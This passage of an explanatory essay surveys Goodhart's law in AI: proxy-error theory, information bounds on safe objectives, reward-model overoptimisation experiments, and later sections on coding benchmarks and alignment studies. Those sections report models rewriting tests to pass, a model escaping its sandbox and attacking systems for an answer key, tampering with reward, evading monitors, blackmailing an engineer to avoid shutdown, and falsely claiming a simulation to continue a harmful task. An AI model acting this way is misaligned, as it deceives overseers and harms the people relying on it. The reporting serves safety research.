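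A small error in the proxy can also cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose proxy gives a small reward for being in a state that is only a means to the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent then needs 10,000 steps to get back to where it can try again. The average reward is about 0.01 per step. If the proxy mistakenly gives 0.02 for each step in the intermediate state, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there for ever and never reach the goal.

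In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude from these results that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for human preferences leaves so much unconstrained that the error can grow large. They also argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, since that would require a mathematical description of the true goal, and people who had one wouldn't need a proxy. They therefore recommend that developers set a limit on optimisation before they reach that point.

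Nobody can calculate the turning point for a real system, but not knowing which case applies is no reason to assume the worst one. The theorems cover only a handful of distributions, chosen partly because they made the mathematics manageable, and the little direct evidence on reward models suggests light tails. The argument would be stronger if there were a reason to expect large errors to cluster around bad outcomes in particular.

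### Proxies that leave something out

Competition for resources is one such reason. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better, but each uses up some of a limited stock of resources. The designers give an AI system a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the system gradually increases the proxy's value as far as it can.

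Their example is a website that recommends content. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because these are easier to measure, so the system moves resources towards them. The total value rises at first, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total value is then about 14.1, which is less than at the start.

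In this example the loss stops there because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is impossible or very bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, every fixed proxy that omits something eventually does more harm than good, whatever algorithm the system uses. Diminishing returns are a typical way to meet the first condition, since the tenth unit of revenue is worth less to people than the first, while the last remaining unit of well-being is worth a great deal.

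The model assumes that every omitted attribute uses resources the system could use elsewhere. This is often true of money, time and attention, but some valued things support each other. A farmer who cares only about milk still has to keep the cows healthy, and a website can't show advertisements to people who have left. When an omitted attribute helps produce one that the proxy includes, the system has a reason to preserve it, at least until it finds a substitute.

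Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies, such as stopping the system from changing anything the proxy doesn't mention. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but the approach requires a way to protect many attributes that nobody has managed to list.

Another is to let people revise the proxy as the world changes. At each step they list the attributes on which an extra unit of resources would do the most good. At the start of the website example, a unit spent on revenue adds seven times as much value as a unit spent on diversity, so revenue belongs in the proxy. Once all four attributes are at 5, there is no more reason to include revenue than any of the others. If people revise the proxy often enough, and the system changes the world slowly enough in between, they can guarantee an improvement at every step until too many attributes matter equally.

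This guarantee holds only if the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't interfere with people's ability to revise its goal. Without the first assumption, the system might destroy any amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the safest choice is to switch it off at once. In theory, the system reaches the best possible state if people combine both remedies by letting it trade only the most valuable attribute against the least valuable one while everything else stays fixed.

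### How much information a safe goal needs

Instead of asking which attributes a proxy omits, one can ask how much designers would have to tell a very capable agent before it was safe to let it pursue their goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a lower limit. Their setting works as follows:

1. The designer values each possible outcome at some number between −1 and 1. An outcome is a whole course of events, such as everything that a program's users and logs will show from now on.
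2. The designer gives the agent a proxy, which also scores outcomes. The proxy can come from code, written principles or human ratings, but the designer has to fix it before anyone knows what the environment will make possible.
3. The agent learns how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

The proxy is "consequentialist", meaning it scores only what happens, not how the agent brings it about. The model does not cover rules that forbid a particular action whatever its results, or training an agent to imitate people.

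The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The contemporary value is the best that an agent can expect if it acts without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but does little damage. The primordial value is the best that the designer can expect from a highly capable agent that pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's. In the cases Marklund and colleagues consider, this is much lower than the contemporary value, because the agent skilfully rearranges the world for a goal the designer doesn't share. They set a safety threshold between the two values and call any result below it catastrophic.

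A catastrophe here is an outcome worse than some threshold, where the threshold is no better than the result of leaving the agent switched off. It need not be the end of the world. In one example, an agent manages the software for an electricity grid, and its proxy counts outages and simulation tests passed. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This makes a huge blackout much more likely. An incompetent agent couldn't have got such a change accepted.

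Marklund and colleagues proved that, to keep the expected result at or above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about what the designer wants:

bits required ≥ *D* ÷ *A*

*A* is the attainability. For any one outcome, this is the chance that a capable agent trying to bring it about could succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and the formula uses the most attainable outcome. *D* is a KL divergence that depends on the safety threshold *T* and a baseline term *B*:

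*D* = *T* log₂(*T* ÷ *B*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*) ÷ (1 − *B*))

In general, *B* is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. In the simplest version of the model, where each outcome is either safe (1) or unsafe (0), one can read *B* as the share of safe outcomes and *T* as the required chance of getting one.

With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, *D* is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. Dividing *D* by the attainability gives 2.33 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes.

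The division is there because the designer has to prepare for outcomes that turn out to be impossible. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the agent has to go about a million places down its ranking to find one it can achieve. The designer needs half of the outcomes in that list to be safe, when only 1% would be safe by chance, and this requires about 2.33 bits per place.

### Whether the amount is prohibitive

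Many photographs take up more than 290 kilobytes. A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so conveying this much information through choices alone would take at least 2.3 million of them, which is a lot of work but possible. Text about human preferences can also supply some of the information. The paper's conclusion that a safe proxy would need a prohibitive amount of information therefore holds only if safe outcomes are much rarer, or individual outcomes much less attainable, than in this calculation. The table keeps the threshold at 0.5 and varies the other two numbers.

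| Baseline term | Attainability of one in 1,000 | One in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 290 bytes | 290 kilobytes | 290 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 21 kilobytes | 21 megabytes | 21 gigabytes |
| 2 to the power of −16 trillion | 1,000 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 1 billion terabytes |

The rarity of safe outcomes alone adds little to *D*, because *D* grows with the logarithm of that rarity. Even if only one outcome in 10¹⁰⁰ were safe, the designer might need only 21 megabytes.

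Marklund and colleagues get their much larger figure from the example of a coding agent. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, since an outcome includes every future prompt and log, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But their formula depends on the information needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of one. The two amounts are similar only if safe outcomes are about as rare as in the last row of the table.

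They might be that rare if one counts every possible sequence of logs, most of which are gibberish. But then a short description such as "the power stays on", which fits in a few bytes, rules out more sequences than anyone could list.

The theorem doesn't allow such shortcuts, because it assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. This assumption is clearly false of real preferences, and today's models routinely generalise from examples. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, but the values of different groups are still independent.

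The second version depends on the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. The paper argues that this may be no higher than the chance of reaching a particular outcome, if similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, but that is an extreme assumption. Suppose instead that a group contains 1,000 outcomes and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. At least one is then attainable about one time in 1,000, and the requirement in the worked example falls from 290 kilobytes to 290 bytes. If the group is as broad as "the agent switches itself off", it is almost always attainable and the bound falls to a couple of bits, but the resulting agent is safe without being useful.

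The case for expecting catastrophe therefore depends on the theorem's assumption that the outcomes people would accept have no reasonably compact description that still applies in situations nobody foresaw. If such a description exists, the bound gives no reason to expect catastrophe, but it doesn't rule catastrophe out, because it only sets the minimum amount of information needed. A proxy could contain gigabytes of accurate information about human preferences and still rank one disastrous outcome highest.

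The model also treats what people value as unrelated to what the agent can attain. People have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, so outcomes that are easy to reach from the present are probably better than a random sample. This may hold for small changes but fail for a superintelligence, which could reach outcomes very far from the present.

### Limiting the pressure

An agent with too little information for perfect optimisation can still be useful if it optimises less. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They start with the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment, and apply the Boltzmann optimiser from the railway junction example to the proxy scores. They prove that, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy, combined with some setting of the dial above zero, does better than no optimisation. The only condition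 is that some of the initial policies sometimes turn out better than others.

A small example shows why a moderate amount of optimisation can be best. An agent chooses among three kinds of plan. Poor plans have a true value of 0 and a proxy score of 0, and good plans have 1 for both. The third kind exploits a flaw in the proxy, with a true value of −1 and a proxy score of 2. Initially, 50% of the plans are poor, 49.9% are good and 0.1% exploit the flaw.

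| Pressure | Chance of a good plan | Chance of an exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 91.7% | 3.7% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 97.8% | −0.96 |

Under low optimisation pressure, the agent mostly learns to avoid poor plans, which are common. Exploits are so rare that the flaw in the goal hardly matters. As the pressure increases, the agent comes to favour exploits despite their rarity because they score higher.

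Goldilocks' Law guarantees only some improvement, which might be tiny. The proof uses a specially constructed proxy, a faint copy of the true goal plus random noise. Real proxies may have systematic flaws that do harm even under slight optimisation pressure. In the railway junction, for instance, slight pressure made the expected result a little worse. The theorem also doesn't identify the best setting. The claim that too much pressure is catastrophic comes from the information bound, so it is subject to the same doubts about independence.

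Developers already limit optimisation pressure by stopping training early or penalising drift. Maier and colleagues would also consider restricting the size of the model, so that it can't optimise beyond a certain point. All these methods sacrifice some of the benefit. For example, an agent that stays close to what people already do is unlikely to find a cure that nobody has thought of.

One practical answer to the missing turning point is to check a sample of results with a slower and better measure, such as a panel of experts, and stop when those results no longer improve. This is sensible if the decline is gradual and the damage is reversible, but it doesn't help if the first exploit is catastrophic. In the example above, the setting with the best average still yields an exploit 3.7% of the time. The true result also may not have a single peak. For one kind of error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's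 calculations suggested that it rises, falls and then rises again to a higher level, although they warn that the numerical result may not be reliable.

Real systems don't optimise perfectly. The agent in the information bound knows its environment and always finds the highest-scoring policy, whereas developers typically train a model for a limited time and then release it with its parameters fixed. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a model is safe. Its limited ability keeps it away from the extreme end of the curve, but Maier and colleagues point out that imperfect training also adds errors. Weak optimisation therefore reduces the pressure on a flawed goal while making it less certain what that goal is.

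### Learning preferences during use

The bound also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead keep learning what people want while it works, much as Russell proposed. They don't prove how much this would help, but their simplest model gives an idea. Most of the 2.33 million bits go toward outcomes the agent will never be able to reach. An agent that already knows its environment can skip these outcomes and ask only about those it can reach. If 1% of those are safe, it will find a safe one after about 100 yes-or-no questions on average.

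Keeping preferences separate makes them easier to update. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares building preferences into a model's training with training it only to estimate probabilities and applying the preferences afterwards. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should act whenever its probability exceeds 10%. If missing it is later judged only four times as bad, the cut-off moves to 20% without retraining the model. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, the separate approach is at least as good for every decision problem of this type. The proof assumes that people use the probabilities correctly, but Gans cites a study in which radiologists often overrode accurate AI estimates with worse judgements of their own.

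The same weakness limits an agent that asks questions. In the example with 100 questions, suppose people recognise every safe outcome but mistakenly approve one unsafe outcome in 100. Because unsafe outcomes are 99 times as common, the first outcome they approve has only about an even chance of being safe. If safe outcomes were one in a million, people would have to approve fewer than one unsafe outcome in a million to get the same odds. And if the agent chooses what to ask about by predicting what people will approve, their approval becomes the new proxy.

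## Experiments that train AI systems against imperfect measures

If researchers choose the true goal themselves, they can run experiments to find the point at which more optimisation starts to do harm. They train a system on a proxy for that goal, keep the score on the true goal out of training, and record both scores as they optimise harder or switch to more capable systems.

### A reward model in place of people

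Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for later work. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place. The experiment had four steps:

1. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always marked the one it scored higher.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices. These were the proxies.
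3. They optimised a language model against one proxy at a time. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest.
4. The gold model scored the resulting answers.

On average, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Results on individual questions were much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" out of 10 answers. Out of 100, it picked a confused description of a tornado. That description got nearly four times the sponge's proxy score, but its gold score was below the original model's average. Out of 30,000, the proxy picked a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

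To draw the average curves, the researchers needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point. They used

*d* = √KL

where KL is the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). They took the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-*n* sampling nobody has to measure it, since it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The fitted formulas for *R*, the gain in gold score, are

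best-of-*n* sampling: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. Roughly, *α* controls the early gain and *β* controls how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that gain. The second formula can't be right very close to *d* = 0, where its slope would be infinite, but it extrapolated better than the alternatives tested.

Suppose, for illustration, that *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25 for best-of-*n* sampling. The curve peaks at *d* = *α* ÷ (2*β*) = 2, where the gain is *α*² ÷ (4*β*) = 1.

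| Answers generated | Distance *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

With these numbers, the first ten answers give most of the available gain, and the decline after the peak is slow. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = *e* raised to the power (*α*/*β* − 1).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. A successful prediction is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

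The fall also rules out the simplest model of the proxy's errors, in which they are normally distributed and independent of the gold score, because more selection would then always have helped a little. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, among ordinary answers, longer ones may be better, and a proxy that has learned this will keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

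The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model. However, the gold model is only a stand-in for what people want, and the experiment does not measure the gap between those two, which is another source of over-optimisation.

### How later experiments changed the picture

Some developers skip the reward model and train a language model directly on people's choices, but over-optimisation occurs with these methods too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true score and found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length can't be the whole explanation.

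More preference data raises the peak, but the 2022 experiment produced no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one using larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

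√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Letting the model drift further pays off only until *K* is about as large as ln *M*. After that, the data can't support any more optimisation.

The returns to data are therefore very low. With 600 comparisons, ln *M* is 6.4, and with 300,000 it is 12.6. Five hundred times as much data supports almost twice the divergence and raises the square root by only 40%. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

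The exact curve is less certain than the diminishing returns, because a formula using ln *M* without the square root fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. The pattern held when noise changed about a third of the preference labels. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted ready-made answers and did not train a language model by reinforcement learning, so they have yet to test the formula in that setting or with human judgements. Their theory sets an upper limit on the gain, and they prove that a suitable set of comparisons and a suitable proxy can get within a constant factor of that limit. The theory explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it falls.

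### Sudden changes in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies for the true score in four simulated tasks: controlling cars, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing a video game. They varied the agent's capability, mainly by changing the size of its neural network. As the networks grew, the true score fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it fell abruptly.

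In one of the traffic simulations, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones kept the average speed high by stopping the car on the ramp, so that traffic on the highway didn't have to slow down for it.

Keeping a car from merging onto a motorway can raise the average speed, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and would have to slow to 28 to let one more in. If it merges, the average speed is 28. If it stays stopped on the ramp, the average is 20 × 30 ÷ 21, or about 28.6, but its passengers never reach their destination.

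A network too small to find this trick does reasonably well on both measures, so developers who test only small networks get no warning. Checking whether the proxy and the true score are correlated doesn't help much either, because in most of the cases where the agents exploited the proxy, the two scores had a clear positive correlation even after training. This fits the mathematical result that a high correlation on ordinary options doesn't guarantee that the proxy will track the true score under strong optimisation.

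Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the change automatically by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of their detectors did little better than chance on at least one task.

More capability did not always do harm. For one of the video-game proxies, larger networks flew the plane better, and both the proxy and true scores went up. The result also depends on what the experimenters call the true goal. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's medical risk and the "true" goal was the cost to someone who couldn't easily afford treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, so the experimenters counted them as worse, though many patients would disagree.

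Capability had a different effect in the 2022 reward-model experiment. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### Coding tasks that nobody can pass honestly

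*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes reward hacking by today's language models that ranges from padding answers with flattery to altering the tests that produce the score. A program's tests are still a proxy, even if they seem more objective than a person's opinion, because they check a few results and ignore how the program reached them. The survey calls reward hacking an inevitable result of optimising a compressed version of what people want. That is too strong, since four of the nine flawed proxies above did no harm as the networks grew.

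*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat on coding tasks. It uses two established sets of programming problems, with the tests changed to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the instructions imply 2. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests. A model can therefore pass only by cheating, either by changing the tests or by writing code that satisfies them but violates the instructions.

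GPT-5, then one of the leading models, cheated on 76% of tasks based on large, realistic software projects when one expected test result was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected result, it cheated on 2.9%.

These rates don't measure how often GPT-5 cheats on work it can do honestly. They also depend heavily on the set-up, as the cases with contradictory tests show.

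| Change | Type of task | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | Large projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | Large projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

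The strict instructions told the models to stop and explain if a test was wrong. This nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but reduced it much less on large projects. Letting models opt out of the task worked better there, at least for OpenAI's models, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

Zhong and colleagues also found a small version of the trade-off between benefit and harm. Letting models resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised the average pass rate on honest tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but the models did worse on honest tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored that performance but blocked only some kinds of cheating.

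AI monitors that reviewed the transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on large projects, where cheating was most common.

### When cheating spreads

Most of the reward hacking in the earlier literature did little damage, as Marklund and colleagues point out, and developers could usually fix it by changing the objective. Reward hacking is more worrying if a model that learns to cheat on tests also starts to misbehave elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that this can happen.

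A later Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on a larger scale. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's larger models, on 80 tasks from its real training programme that they knew were open to cheating. They wanted to approximate what might have happened if Anthropic had put little effort into preventing cheating.

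The model learned to cheat, and its misconduct extended far beyond the training tasks. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its restricted environment and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. Before this training, it had never launched an unauthorised attack in these exercises.

This before-and-after comparison is good evidence that something in the training caused the change, but it can't by itself separate the effect of cheating from the effect of so much extra training. The developers also left in flaws they would normally try to remove, so the result shows what weak precautions can lead to, not how often the change would occur in models that companies release.

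The model misbehaved only when a test had an obvious grader and misbehaving would have earned a higher score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task. That counts against the idea that a flawed reward automatically produces an agent with long-term ambitions. But misconduct this narrow is also hard to find, because a developer could run many ordinary safety tests on the model and see nothing wrong.

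### Better rewards and limits on drift

In the 2022 experiment, penalising the language model for drifting from its original behaviour worked no better than stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalty slowed the drift and so could prevent the fall in the gold score, but it didn't raise the peak. Gao and colleagues caution that other training settings might give a different result. The rise and fall of the gold score fits Marklund and colleagues' argument that optimisation within the right limits can be valuable even when the proxy is flawed.

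A better proxy raises the peak. Larger reward models lost less of their early gain, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

Developers can also collect fresh judgements and retrain the proxy as the language model changes. If each round works as well as the first, covering the same total distance *d* in *k* rounds adds *βd* ln *k* to the final gold score. With *β* at 0.25 and *d* at 2, four rounds would add about 0.7. This prediction comes from the fitted formula, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail if the rounds became too short.

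For coding and other work graded by automatic tests, improving the reward means finding and fixing the flaws in each task. Qi and colleagues think that removing every flaw from large-scale training is very hard, and expect it to get harder as models improve. Some researchers therefore try to limit what a model learns from cheating. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting a flaw is acceptable, or even helpful, so that cheating doesn't involve disobeying anyone. They hope this will keep the model from becoming disobedient in general.

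*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies like these can hide the wider misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that replacing inoculation prompts with training on artificial documents did not protect a model against misbehaviour spreading from reward hacking.

### Teaching reasons and character

Misbehaviour can also have causes other than a faulty reward. Earlier Claude models sometimes acted badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and so had not prepared the models to act as agents with tools. The researchers suspect that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned from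 their original training text, including science fiction about AI.

As a remedy, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well, but this worked poorly until they added reasons for the good behaviour.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of good behaviour | 15% |
| Examples that also explain the reasons | About 3% |
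| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 1% |

A very different set of examples, in which an AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, did as well as the largest set in the table with only about a twenty-eighth of the text. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

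The advice examples also improved the model's results on a separate, broader audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test result but did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with the safety test as the proxy. Training on a test makes it less useful for judging whether a model is safe.

Kutasov and colleagues got a further improvement by training on documents about the constitution combined with stories of AIs behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of this material resembled the test. The benefits also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which removes a worry that training for skill would erase the good character.

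These experiments show that some training carries over much further than other training, but a 19% blackmail rate is still high, and success on one group of tests leaves many situations unexamined. A follow-up study published by Anthropic used other simulated workplaces and found AI agents altering records and hiding a code change.

### Whether more capable models behave worse

In the coding experiment, more capable models generally cheated more, but this was not true of every developer's models. The newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's models showed less improvement. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on Anthropic's own tests, reports that the later Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rates of the models compared on impossible coding problems, though it still cheated at rates of 37.5% and 20% in two conditions.

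Rates of more serious misconduct have also fallen. In 2026, after some of its models had gained access to real systems during misconfigured security tests, Anthropic built a simulation of the most worrying case. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic could not find a single cause for the poor reasoning behind this conduct, but adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced it.

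Released models differ in both capability and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of capability. A more capable model may find more ways to cheat and may also have had better safety training. The 2022 experiments with agents of different sizes separated the two factors more cleanly, but those agents were far simpler than today's models.

Another difficulty is that models now often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* found that Claude misbehaved less when it wrote that it was in a test than when it wrote that the situation was real. If this holds generally, tests make models look safer than they are.

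The 2026 simulation suggests the opposite. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have behaved better in a real system. But Anthropic found reason to doubt such statements when it re-ran parts of the original Mythos 5 case with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unmistakable. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier reasoning were much more likely to take it as a sign that the system was real. The model may therefore have claimed to be in a simulation partly as an excuse to continue the task.

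A model's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence about why it acted, and discarding the runs in which a model mentions being tested is not enough to correct a test result. The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors, which accepted that the systems were simulated and would have missed the case.

Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misconduct this serious. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The company has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

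Rare failures would be hard to find even if models behaved identically in tests and in use. If a model misbehaves in 0.3% of cases, a developer who runs 1,000 independent tests has about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Over a million uses, the same rate would produce about 3,000 failures.

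## Benefits and harms recorded in systems in use

Widespread use can reveal benefits as well as rare failures. Evidence from real use is harder to interpret than an experiment, because nobody wrote down the true goal beforehand and several things usually changed at once. One can still ask of each case what the system optimised, what people wanted, and whether the difference explains the result. Sometimes it does, but in other cases the system made an ordinary mistake or worked very well for someone with bad intentions.

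### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a narrow system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the chain. Its developers trained it on roughly 170,000 shapes measured in laboratories, using a loss function that fell as the predicted atoms got closer to their measured positions.

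That proxy is close to what biologists want, and outsiders could check it. In a 2020 competition, entrants predicted protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not published, so nobody could tune a system to the answers. AlphaFold did far better than any rival. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries have used the database.

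These figures come from the company that built the system, and they count its users without measuring whether its predictions have led to cures. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) found that even very confident predictions sometimes differ from laboratory measurements, and recommended treating predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses. These errors are tolerable because a biologist who relies on a wrong prediction will often discover the mistake in the next experiment.

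Optimising too hard for AlphaFold's scores can produce proteins that fail in the lab. *Robust deep learning-based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to design new proteins by searching for chains that AlphaFold confidently predicted would fold into a suitable shape. Most of these proteins were insoluble when the researchers made them, apparently because the search had found chains that suited AlphaFold's scoring instead of chains that fold well. When the researchers kept the shapes but used a second network, ProteinMPNN, to choose the chains, most of the proteins dissolved.

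### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check some kinds of answer almost completely. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A wrong proof almost never passes, however hard a system searches for one, so more optimisation should keep helping.

Powerful optimisation has helped a great deal in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 372 results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. About 63% of the published results solve the whole problem and another 27% solve special cases, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it attempted. The computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.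 OpenAI withdrew three results within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

One of the 372 results settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. It concerns colouring the points of a network under rules that each connect two points, so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, a computer can find it quickly. The conjecture is about networks in which even the best colouring breaks a few rules. It says that, with enough colours, no efficient method can distinguish a network where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from one where no colouring obeys more than 1%. This assumes, as nearly everyone does, that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture as one of the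 most famous open questions in theoretical computer science.

The proof shows where better algorithms aren't worth looking for. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that it implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard technique is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. One such problem is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and computer scientists can now stop looking for an efficient method that guarantees more.

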